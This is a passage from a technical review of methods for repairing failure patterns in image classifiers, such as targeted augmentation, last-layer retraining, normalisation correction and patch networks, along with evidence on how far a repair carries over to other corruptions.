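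SafeFix also compares the number of failing slices before and after the repair. For ResNet-18 on CelebA, the number fell from ten to four when the repair targeted all three attributes together, and to seven when it targeted only sad expressions. On ImageNet10 it fell from 13 to seven. These are larger changes, and they suggest that targeting a combination works better than targeting one attribute. But SafeFix used the same validation images to choose the slices and to score the repair, and slices chosen for low scores tend to do better the next time even without a repair. Retraining the classifier without the new pictures and counting again would have shown how many slices drop off the list anyway. The totals after the repair could also include new failing slices, so they don't establish the paper's claim that the repair introduces no new errors.

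Another experiment tested whether the diagnosis matters. Yellow hair was a failing slice for the CLIP classifier. Red hair was rare, but accuracy on it was not low enough to count as failing. Adding yellow-haired pictures raised accuracy on yellow hair by 5.14 points, while adding red-haired pictures lowered accuracy on red hair by 0.81 points. Xu and colleagues take this as a warning against augmenting slices without a diagnosis. But 0.81 points is only five of the 621 red-haired images, which is too few to show that the extra pictures did harm. The yellow-hair result is better evidence, though part of that gain may come from having selected a slice with a low score.

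SafeFix's approach is plausible, and its overall gains on CelebA are probably too large to be due to chance alone. The evidence that it repairs particular slices is much weaker. Developers who use SafeFix should set aside a second group of labelled images from each slice they want to repair, and avoid using them for diagnosis or for choosing settings.

### Editing without a diagnosis

ALIA (automated language-guided image augmentation), which Dunlap and colleagues published in 2023, generates its own prompts for altering training images. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the procedure. A captioning model captions example images from the conditions where the classifier will be used. GPT-4 then condenses the captions into a short list of descriptions of settings that don't mention any class, and these become the prompts.

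According to *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024), ALIA improved class-balanced accuracy by 7% over other augmentation methods on Waterbirds, a dataset where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. Adding real images still gave higher overall accuracy.

ALIA gets no feedback from the classifier, so many of the images it generates may show settings that the classifier already handles well. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* presents a method that uses such feedback, and reports better results than ALIA with less data. A developer could target ALIA at the classifier's failures by using only failure cases as the example images, but captions of those images can mention only what is visible, which may not be why the classifier failed.

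### Finding real photographs instead

Suitable photographs already exist for many failing slices. AdaVision helps users find them in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned web images. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and marks some results as passes or failures. The next search combines the topic with the embeddings of the failures, so it returns more pictures like them. GPT-3 suggests further topics.

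Gao, Ilharco and colleagues used the tool to find 30 failing topics in six ImageNet classes and fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 20 photographs from each topic. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 photographs from generic searches for the same classes.

| Test images | Before | After 600 generic photographs | After 600 AdaVision photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the failing topics, from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
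| New photographs of the failing topics, from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Control topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

This is much stronger evidence of repair than SafeFix offers. The accuracy before fine-tuning was also measured on new photographs, so the improvement can't come from having picked unusually bad examples. Generic photographs account for about half of the gain on LAION-5B pictures and somewhat less than half on Google pictures. The rest depends on finding the right topics.

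The 19 control topics test whether fixing an error makes the network overcorrect. The network had often mistaken lemons next to tea for consommé, and a careless repair could have taught it to call consommé "lemon". Gao, Ilharco and colleagues therefore included consommé as a control, and accuracy on the controls didn't fall. Xu and colleagues object that AdaVision's simple fine-tuning can damage existing abilities. There is no sign of that here, but Gao, Ilharco and colleagues warn that it could still happen with smaller networks and suggest mixing in original training data to prevent it.

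Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, compared real and generated pictures more directly. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned images, so they tested whether its pictures were more useful than relevant ones retrieved from that collection. They fine-tuned CLIP on one source or the other and then trained a simple classifier on its embeddings. For types of aircraft, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with 139,000 generated pictures and to 82.7% with the same number of retrieved photographs. It took 500,000 generated pictures to match the accuracy from 15,000 retrieved ones.

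Part of the reason is that generated images get details wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels. To separate such mistakes from blur and similar flaws, Geng and colleagues added noise to the real photographs and used Stable Diffusion to remove it, which introduced the generator's flaws but mostly kept the content. For aircraft, any amount of this processing reduced accuracy. But even when the photographs were altered quite strongly, they were still better training data than fully generated images. This supports SafeFix's decision to start from a real image, though SafeFix keeps only its outlines.

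Adding generated aircraft to the retrieved photographs also gave lower accuracy than using the photographs alone. By contrast, synthetic pictures used alongside style transfer improved robustness in experiments by Siedel and colleagues, but those pictures supplemented a small dataset rather than a large supply of relevant photographs. Geng and colleagues studied whole classes, not failing slices, and left robustness for future work. They also used Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 to 1.5, because no other modern generator had public training data to search. Newer generators may draw more of the aircraft engines correctly.

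None of these studies compared generated and retrieved pictures of the same failing slice. Xu and colleagues left HiBug2 out of their comparison because that method collects real images. They suggest using their filter on photographs from the web, which would be sensible because retrieved pictures can have wrong labels too.

Retrieval also works only if the collection contains suitable images. Searching all two billion LAION-2B captions for aircraft type names yielded only 139,000 usable images, and an unusual combination of attributes may have almost no matches. CLIP searches become less reliable as descriptions get more complicated, and web collections are a poor source of satellite or medical images. Geng and colleagues cite a study in which a classifier trained on images from a version of Stable Diffusion adapted for medicine did better than one trained on medical images retrieved from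 LAION.

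## Updating a trained classifier without full retraining

A repair should take less computation than full retraining, but papers on repair by augmentation rarely measure the difference. Yu and colleagues fine-tune every weight on the whole CIFAR-10 training set for up to 500 epochs, stopping early if the validation loss hasn't fallen for ten epochs. Their learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, is 0.1, a common starting value for a network with random weights but high for fine-tuning. The consistency loss also needs the network's output for three versions of every picture, so each epoch covers 150,000 pictures instead of 50,000. Apart from starting from trained weights, this looks much like training from scratch, and Yu and colleagues give no repair times.

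SafeFix trains for 20 epochs, as long as the original training. Xu and colleagues describe all three of their networks as starting from random weights, but the ViT-B/16 used on ImageNet10 had probably trained on a larger dataset first. It reaches 97.46% before any repair, while ResNet-18 reaches only 71.81%. Vision transformers usually need far more than ImageNet10's 10,400 training images to do so well from random weights. The description is believable for CelebA, where ViT-B/16 scores lower than the much smaller ResNet-18.

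### How fine-tuning causes forgetting

Updates that take less compute than full retraining start from the existing weights and change them less. They must also avoid forgetting, a loss of accuracy on images the classifier used to label correctly. Forgetting happens because the classifier uses the same weights for old and new images.

Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the new images, meaning the list of how fast that loss rises as each weight increases, and let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the same for the old images. Training on the new images alone moves the weights by $-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on the old images becomes

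$$J_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta\,g_{\text{new}}) \approx J_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

A small gradient step on the new images also lowers the loss on the old images if the dot product of the two gradients is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative. For example, in a network with two weights, $g_{\text{new}} = (2, 1)$ and $g_{\text{old}} = (-1, 1)$ have a dot product of $-2 + 1 = -1$, so a step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises the old loss by about 0.1.

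Two simple methods lower both losses. The first is to train on both sets, which uses the sum of the gradients, $(1, 2)$. The second is to freeze the first weight (leave it unchanged), which reduces the step to $(0, 1)$, so the new loss falls more slowly. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which weights to freeze.

A trained network can quickly forget what it learned. In the blur experiments by Vasiljevic and colleagues, the network lost most of its accuracy on sharp images after three epochs of training on heavily blurred images alone.

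### Why freezing weights saves less time than it seems

Qi and colleagues measured the training time saved by continuing to train three networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, updating a single neuron, one layer, one block or the whole network. They used 100 failure cases to find the part of the network with the largest gradient. The table gives clean accuracy and training time in minutes.

| Part updated | ResNet-18 | Time | ResNet-50 | Time | ResNet-101 | Time |
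|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.00% | – | 85.17% | – | 85.31% | – |
| One neuron | 85.18% | 11 | 85.23% | 68 | 85.39% | 114 |
| One layer | 85.16% | 10 | 85.24% | 69 | 85.41% | 83 |
| One block | 85.19% | 13 | 85.24% | 66 | 85.47% | 119 |
| Whole network | 85.73% | 24 | 84.80% | 96 | 87.43% | 165 |

Updating one neuron in ResNet-18 took 45% as long as updating the whole network. Every training step still has to run the image through all the layers and then trace the error back to the neuron, so freezing the other weights saves only the work of computing their gradients. The saving depends mostly on how close the trainable weights are to the output, because each step has to trace the error back through every layer after them.

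Block-level updating gave 19 more correct images out of 10,000 on ResNet-18, seven more on ResNet-50 and 16 more on ResNet-101. Qi and colleagues call this an impressive improvement and a good compromise. In the 2023 journal version, they add that they averaged five runs, so the gains may be real, but they are tiny. On TinyImageNet, updating one block gained at most 0.15 points and took at least three quarters as long as updating everything.

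### Correcting the normalisation statistics

The smallest useful update involves no training. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract the channel's mean from each activation and divide the result by the channel's standard deviation. The network stores both values for each channel, as calculated from the training images. Fog or noise shifts the activations, so the stored values no longer match them.

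Suppose a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in training, but has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 on foggy pictures. An activation of 1.5 is one standard deviation above the mean for foggy pictures. If the layer normalizes it with the stored training statistics, the result is $(1.5 - 2)/1 = -0.5$, so later layers process the feature as weaker than usual. With the foggy statistics, the result is $(1.5 - 1)/0.5 = 1$.

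Schneider, Rusak and colleagues tested this correction in 2020 in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. It needs only unlabelled pictures with the corruption, and takes about as much computation as classifying them. It lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2. AugMix combined with stylised pictures reached 64.9, but requires a long training run. The comparison somewhat favours the correction, because it uses pictures with the same corruption as the test and AugMix does not. However, a developer repairing an observed corruption has such pictures.

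The learned weights don't change, so a developer can undo the update by restoring the old normalisation statistics. While the statistics from foggy images are in place, though, the network normalises clear images with the wrong values. A camera that sees both kinds of weather would need a way to switch between the two sets. Standard patch-based networks such as ViT-B/16 don't store these statistics, so the method doesn't apply to them.

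### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, it turns 2,048 features into 1,000 scores and uses about 2 million of the network's 25.6 million parameters. With two classes, the layer has only 4,098 parameters.

Retraining only the last layer can help only if the earlier layers already compute the right features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the earlier layers often do. They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds, a dataset where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and most waterbirds appear in front of water. They tested the networks on ordinary pictures and on pictures of the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background. The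 table gives accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, such as waterbirds on land.

| Training birds on their usual background | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row was trained without any pictures of birds on the "wrong" background, and it failed badly on such pictures. When the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had learned what the birds look like but gave the background too much weight.

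A simplified last layer with two features, one for the bird and one for the background, illustrates how retraining can correct a misclassification. Each feature is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the score is the bird feature plus twice the background feature. A waterbird on land scores $1 - 2 = -1$, so the classifier calls it a landbird. If retraining changes the weights to 2 for the bird and 0.2 for the background, the score becomes $2 - 0.2 = 1.8$, and the classifier correctly calls it a waterbird.

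Kirichenko and colleagues call the method deep feature reweighting. They run a small set of labelled pictures, with equal numbers from each group, through the frozen layers and fit a new last layer to the resulting features. The features don't change, so a developer can compute them once and store them, which is why the method takes much less computation than updating a neuron in the middle of the network. On the usual tests for misleading backgrounds and similar clues, it matched or beat more complicated methods. For large networks trained on ImageNet, it took minutes on one graphics card and reduced their reliance on backgrounds and textures.

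The pictures used for the update should be new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues got much better results with held-out pictures than with reused training pictures, probably because a network fits its training pictures so closely that their features misrepresent how it handles new ones. Collecting the held-out set can be the expensive part, since someone has to label the group as well as the class, and the failing groups are rare. The standard Waterbirds training set, for example, has only 56 waterbirds on land.

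Training a new last layer can't fix some failures. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose top half was a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half was a harder image. In the most extreme version, the digit always predicted the label during training, and the networks got every picture wrong in the worst group, where the two halves disagreed. A new last layer still recovered high accuracy when the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing. It did not when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck, because the earlier layers had not learned enough about the photographs.

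SafeFix's lipstick classifier would be a good candidate for this method. Its training set already includes 2,484 red-haired people, so a developer could set some aside, train the classifier on the rest and fit a new last layer before generating any pictures. All of Xu and colleagues' baselines add generated pictures, so their experiments don't show whether generation was necessary.

### Tuning selected layers

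Lee, Chen and colleagues compared updates to different parts of a network in their 2022 paper *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. With a small set of labelled images from the new conditions, training part of the network often worked as well as training all of it, or better. The best part to train was the first layers for image corruptions, a middle block for new subtypes of known classes (such as different breeds in a broad animal class), and the last layer for misleading clues such as backgrounds.

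Noise disturbs the edge and texture filters at the start of the network, so later layers receive damaged input. A new last layer can only reweight that input, but an early layer that learns to filter out the noise lets the rest of the network work as before. With a misleading background, the early filters work correctly, but the last layer combines their outputs wrongly.

Tuning only the first layers does more to limit forgetting and overfitting than to save time, because backpropagation still has to run through the whole network. The simplest way to find the right layers to tune is to try each block separately and compare the results on held-out failures and clean images, which requires a training run for each block.

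### Old images and old weights

If the developer still has the training data, mixing it with the new images is the most dependable protection against forgetting. Because every weight can change, this approach suits both low-level and semantic failures. Vasiljevic and colleagues needed only three epochs of training on such a mix to recover most of the accuracy lost to defocus. This is far less training than up to 500 epochs at a high learning rate, but it relied on a known blur function and the full training set.

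Averaging the old and new weights doesn't need the old images for training. After fine-tuning on the new images, the developer computes

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, a weight that was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards becomes 0.3. The developer tries several values of $\alpha$ and keeps the one that best balances accuracy on the failure cases with accuracy on clean images. Each trial takes one pass over the validation images, so fine-tuning accounts for nearly all the computation.

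*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested weight averaging on nine tasks where CLIP did poorly. Averaging raised CLIP's accuracy on those tasks by 15 to 60 percentage points, and its ImageNet accuracy stayed within one point of the original. These were whole tasks rather than failure patterns, and CLIP is a large network with very broad training, so a small classifier may not behave the same way. Averaging also depends on the two sets of weights being fairly close. After hundreds of epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, weights halfway between the two could perform worse than either set.

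### Editing a rule or searching for better weights

Some repairs need few or no new images. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues change how one layer responds to a particular concept. For instance, if a classifier fails on vehicles in snow, they edit the layer to respond to snow as it does to road. One example image can be enough to specify the edit.

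A simplified version shows why such an edit can leave most other images alone. Let $W$ be the layer's weights, $k$ the features for snow, scaled to length one, and $v$ the output the layer gives for road. The edited weights are

$$W' = W + (v - Wk)\,k^\top$$

The layer now maps the snow feature $k$ to $W'k = v$. Features whose dot product with $k$ is zero give the same output as before. Features that overlap with $k$ by half get half the change, so the layer's output for an image of a white wall might change too. The developer also has to know which concept causes the failure. The method suits "snow under a car" much better than sensor noise, which has no single location in the image.

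Arachne, which Sohn and colleagues introduced in 2019, repairs a classifier by changing a few of its weights, and it doesn't need a description of the failure. According to Yu and colleagues, it uses images that the classifier labelled incorrectly and correctly to find the weights suspected of causing the errors. It then searches for better values with particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly moves each candidate solution in a group towards the best values that it and the group have found so far. Candidates score higher for fixing failures and preserving correct answers. Because Arachne changes few weights, it should disturb the classifier's other behaviour less than retraining does, but its original tests used deliberately under-trained networks, where improvements are easier to find.

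Apricot also adjusts weights directly, but it takes a lot of compute. It trains many copies of the network on random parts of the training data. For each failure case, it averages the weights of the copies that get the image right, separately averages the weights of those that get it wrong, and uses the two averages to adjust the original network. It then trains the adjusted network on all the data and repeats the process.

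### Rebuilding a block

ArchRepair changes the layout of one block as well as its weights. To choose the block, Qi and colleagues first give each neuron a suspicion score borrowed from software debugging. If $m$ is the share of misclassified images that activate the neuron and $c$ the share of correctly classified ones, the score is

$$s = \frac{m}{m + c}$$

A neuron that is active on 60% of the failures and 20% of the other images scores 0.75. Qi and colleagues then scale this score by how much the neuron's gradient on the failures differs from the average, and pick the block with the most high-scoring neurons.

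Inside that block, the method lets each step connect to all earlier ones and replaces each connection with a weighted mixture of six operations, including pooling, two types of convolution and no connection. Training alternates between the ordinary weights and the mixture weights. The method then keeps the strongest operation in each mixture and retrains the block in its new form.

The effect of repair depends on the block. On CIFAR-10, repairing the selected block of ResNet-50 raised clean accuracy from 85.17% to 89.58%, while repairing the first block lowered it to 82.12%.

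However, these figures are not evidence that the repair improved clean accuracy. Qi and colleagues use 1,000 misclassified test images for the repair and say they evaluate on the remaining ones. The unrepaired ResNet-18 labels 8,500 of the 10,000 test images correctly, so it would score 94.4% on the 9,000 that remain. ArchRepair's 88.29% is either for those 9,000 images, in which case the repair lowered accuracy, or for all 10,000, in which case the test includes the images used in the repair.

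The corruption results suffer less from this, because there are 50,000 test images for each corruption and removing 1,000 failures raises the original average by only about 1.4 points. For each corruption, Qi and colleagues repaired a separate ResNet-18 and tested it on that same corruption. These are the averages over the 15 types:

| Repair method | CIFAR-10-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 13.7% |
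| SENSEI | 73.0% | 13.9% |
| Arachne | 76.9% | 14.0% |
| Apricot | 77.0% | 13.8% |
| ArchRepair | 77.8% | 14.9% |

On CIFAR-10-C, searching for better weights did almost as well as redesigning a block, but none of the methods made much difference on TinyImageNet-C. Even on CIFAR-10-C, some repairs lowered accuracy on the corruption they were meant to fix. For example, after a repair for JPEG compression, accuracy on JPEG images fell from 78.8% to 78.0% with ArchRepair and to 74.4% with Arachne.

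ArchRepair changes only one block, but there is little evidence that this makes it fast. Qi and colleagues allow up to 500 epochs, the same limit as DeepRepair. They report that, across all the methods they compared, training and repairing a network took an average of about 12 hours for CIFAR-10 and 18 hours for TinyImageNet.

### Adding a small network for the failures

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *PatchNAS*, freeze the whole classifier and add a small network, the patch, that runs only when it seems to be needed. A second component, the gate, decides when that is:

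1. Small probes attached to each stage of the classifier measure how strongly its predictions depend on that stage's weights.
2. The gate learns to predict this measure from an image's activations. If the total exceeds a threshold, it flags the image as a likely failure and selects the stage with the highest value.
3. The patch takes the same input as that stage, and the classifier adds the patch's output to the stage's own before continuing.

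An automatic search chooses the patch's design using unlabelled images from where the classifier is deployed. It trains candidate designs on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. The chosen patch then trains on the labelled failures and the original training images that trigger the gate. Together, these came to 3% to 6% as many images as the other repair methods used.

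Fang and colleagues collected only 100 failure cases for each repair on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on TinyImageNet. The table shows the share of held-out failures fixed, averaged over 15 corruptions and three runs. The TinyImageNet results are for MobileNetV2.

| Repair method | AllConvNet | WideResNet | DenseNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 26.14% | 24.20% | 25.57% | 21.24% |
| Few-Shot Guided Mix | 22.35% | 28.71% | 31.67% | 19.96% |
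| DeepRepair | 31.15% | 31.93% | 32.23% | – |
| PatchNAS | 37.38% | 35.13% | 34.37% | 23.26% |

PatchNAS fixed the highest average share of failures on every network, but it did not lead on every corruption. With AllConvNet, it fixed 58.5% of Gaussian noise failures, compared with 41.8% for DeepRepair. For brightness failures, it fixed 15.4%, compared with DeepRepair's 20.2%. When failures from all 15 corruptions were mixed, PatchNAS fixed 30.3% on WideResNet and AugMix fixed 34.6%.

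DeepRepair's figures here are far below the 69.8% that Yu and colleagues report for WideResNet. It had a tenth as many failures to learn from, which might explain part of the gap. Fang and colleagues also followed the AugMix paper when training the original networks. If that included using AugMix itself, the easier failures were gone before the repair started, so another round of AugMix had little left to fix.

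The patch and its gate increase the number of weights by 8% to 23%, and a developer can send just these to a device instead of a whole new network. Most PatchNAS repairs took under ten minutes, not counting the time for training the probes and searching for a design, which Fang and colleagues suggest doing in advance. They say the other methods take several hours in many cases, but only four of the 19 repair times in their comparison are over two hours. For networks this small, the speed advantage may not justify the added complexity.

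Freezing the classifier guarantees that its original answers are preserved only on images that the gate does not flag as failures. For most corruptions, a randomly chosen failure had at least a 90% chance of scoring higher on the gate than a randomly chosen normal image. The chance was lowest, about 80%, for brightness on AllConvNet. The gate therefore still flags some normal images, and the patch can turn a correct answer on those into a wrong one. Fang and colleagues report accuracy on clean and noisy images combined, which could hide a small loss on the clean ones.

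### Finding out which layers to update

If image corruption causes the failures and the network uses batch normalisation, the developer should first correct the normalisation statistics, which takes minutes and needs no labels. If too many failures remain, the developer can fine-tune the first layers, or fine-tune the whole network on a mix of corrupted and original images. If the failures come from a rare attribute or a misleading background, retraining the last layer is a sensible first step.

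The developer can test that choice before committing to it. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to a network's frozen features to find out what the network had learned. The developer can do the same by fitting a new last layer on some of the failure cases and ordinary images, then checking its accuracy on held-out failures. High accuracy means the network already has the features it needs and the repair is nearly finished. If accuracy stays low even with plenty of examples, the earlier layers probably lack the necessary information, and one of them has to change.

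Some semantic failures also require changes to the earlier layers. If a classifier confuses two aircraft because it never learned to detect their engines, the last layer has no engine feature to reweight. In that case, adding new images and training the earlier layers too is worth the extra effort, with old images mixed in to limit forgetting.

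## How far an improvement carries over to other failures

Fixing one failure pattern changes weights that the classifier also uses on every other image. So far, the effects on other patterns have looked hard to predict. Training on noise improved accuracy on frosted-glass blur but slightly reduced it on fog, and training on defocus blur reduced accuracy on horizontal motion blur. Mintun and colleagues found that accuracy on a corruption depends a lot on how closely the augmentations used in training resemble it.

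### Measuring the resemblance

Comparing changes pixel by pixel wouldn't work, because two samples of the same noise differ at almost every pixel. Mintun and colleagues compare their effects on a network's features instead. They took a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without any of the augmentations under study and used the outputs of its last hidden layer, $\hat f(x)$, to describe a picture $x$. A change $t$, such as a particular blur, then has the features

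$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

averaged over 100 training pictures. Subtracting $\hat f(x)$ mostly removes what the picture shows and leaves the effect of the change.

An augmentation scheme produces many different changes, and averaging them gives a misleading result. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of noise in the mixture fell, the distance between the mixture's average and the noise grew steadily. The error rate, however, stayed low until the share was almost zero. They therefore measure the distance from the corruption to the nearest change in a large sample $A$ from the scheme, which they call the minimal sample distance:

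$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

Here $p_a$ is the augmentation scheme, $p_c$ is the corruption, and $A$ contains 100,000 changes. Suppose a scheme produces changes at (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the corruption's average is at (4, 1). The scheme's own average, (2, 2), is about 2.2 from the corruption's average, but its nearest change is only 1 away. A broad scheme can be close to several corruptions at once by this measure.

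### The test with 512 schemes

Mintun and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts errors by making a scheme from each of the $2^9 = 512$ subsets of the nine simple operations in AugMix. They trained a WideResNet with each scheme and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. For each corruption, they compared the ranking of the schemes by distance with their ranking by error rate. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). For brightness, Mintun and colleagues suspect that the effect varies too much between pictures for an average to describe it.

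Schemes with more operations produce more varied changes, so variety alone could explain part of the correlation. But adding an operation brought a scheme closer mainly to the corruptions that operation resembles. Solarising brought a scheme closer to impulse noise, since both put bright pixels into the picture, but barely changed its distance from motion blur.

The measure also shows less obvious similarities. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square patch of each picture, is close to glass blur. This makes sense because glass blur moves pixels around at random. The similarity may also explain why training on noise helped with glass blur in the experiments by Rusak and colleagues.

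### Corruptions chosen to be unlike the benchmark

If resemblance matters this much, an augmentation could do well on ImageNet-C just because it resembles the benchmark's 15 corruptions. Mintun and colleagues tested this by building a new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar. They created 30 new corruptions from common image filters and types of noise, then kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C, including checkerboards, sparkles and sine waves. They matched the severities so that a normally trained ResNet-50 would make about the same number of errors on both benchmarks. They fixed the selection method before looking at any augmentation's results.

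The table shows the error rates. The last two columns give the improvement over the baseline in percentage points.

| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
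| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of simple operations, and DeepAugment distorts a network's internal representation of the picture. The network in the DeepAugment row used different training settings, so its gains are only approximate.

Patch Gaussian and AugMix were almost tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept about 60% of its gain on the new corruptions and Patch Gaussian only about an eighth. The new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general, because when Mintun and colleagues tested five robust networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation, their error rates changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points.

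Even the smaller gains depend heavily on which corruptions the benchmark contains. Without the checkerboards and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would score about the same as the baseline, while AugMix would still be three points ahead. That type of noise also shows a weakness in the distance measure, which places it far from impulse noise even though the two are conceptually similar.

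A narrow augmentation can also make other failures worse. In the CIFAR-10 version of the experiment, Patch Gaussian raised the error rate on images with chromatic aberration (coloured fringes around objects) from 42.9% to 59.5%.

### Why 1,000 added failures fixed so few others

The experiment with impulse noise and motion blur suggests that a small share of similar pictures is enough to repair a failure. The results in *DeepRepair* seem to conflict with this. Yu and colleagues added 1,000 failures to 50,000 training pictures, so the failures made up about 2% of the total. Fine-tuning WideResNet on this mixture fixed 10% to 39% of the held-out failures with Cutout and 3.5% to 16% with Mixup, depending on the corruption. The 39% was for brightness, where many failures are probably borderline images whose classification any further training might change.

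The most likely explanation is that Yu and colleagues used the same 1,000 pictures in every epoch, so the network could memorise their labels without learning to recognise other objects through noise. If a developer instead adds noise to a new random 2% of the training pictures in each epoch, the network trains on 100,000 noisy pictures over 100 epochs, and about 87% of the training set appears with noise at least once.

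Mintun and colleagues also tested how many different changes a network needs. Ordinary AugMix training would produce about 5 million different changes, but a fixed set of about 1,000 gave the same robust accuracy. Unlike *DeepRepair*, they applied these changes across the whole training set. So the changes don't have to be new each time, as long as the network sees them on many different pictures.

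The experiments also differ in that the pictures Yu and colleagues added and tested were all failure cases, which are harder than average. Neither group reports a direct test, which would fine-tune one copy of a network on 1,000 fixed noisy pictures and another on 1,000 noisy pictures drawn afresh in each epoch. For now, it seems sensible to spread the corruption over the training set, using a function if the developer can write one and style transfer if not.

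Covering other failure patterns as well should reduce accuracy on the targeted ones only slightly. When Mintun and colleagues trained only on the changes most similar to CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was about one point higher than with AugMix, which includes many dissimilar changes. Training only on the least similar changes lowered accuracy by about five points.

### The trade-off between noise and fog

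Resemblance explains why some improvements don't carry over, but not why fixing one failure would make a classifier worse on another corruption. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation based on frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fine details. Noise has a lot of high-frequency content compared with natural pictures, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low frequencies.

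They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise and compared it with other versions of the network. These are some of the accuracies on clean and corrupted pictures:

| Test pictures | Normal training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment | Other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 93.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
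| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% | 90.2% |

Training on noise raised average accuracy over all 15 corruptions from 77.3% to 82.9%, but lowered it by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. Yin and colleagues argue that the network learned to ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones, which fog and contrast changes disturb. To check this, they added noise only at chosen frequencies. The noise-trained network did far better than the normal one at high frequencies, but made more than twice as many errors at the very lowest.

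They also measured what share of a corruption's effect is high-frequency:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(x) - x)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(x) - x\rVert^2}$$

$C(x) - x$ is the difference between the corrupted picture and the original, and $H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. In general, noise training helped more when high frequencies made up a larger share of this difference.

Frequency doesn't fully explain which improvements carry over. Yin and colleagues trained a network on artificial noise with the same frequency content as fog. Its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though it became more resistant to low-frequency noise. They suggest that natural images carry so much information in low frequencies that a network can't easily learn to ignore those frequencies.

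The size of the loss also depends on how the network is trained. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to vary with the dataset, training method and architecture. Yin and colleagues added noise to every training picture, though sometimes very little. On ImageNet, this lowered accuracy on fog by ten points and on contrast by nine. Rusak and colleagues, who left half of each batch unaltered, lost only two points on fog and none on contrast. The two experiments differ in other ways, but training on some unaltered pictures may help preserve accuracy on fog and contrast as well as on clean pictures.

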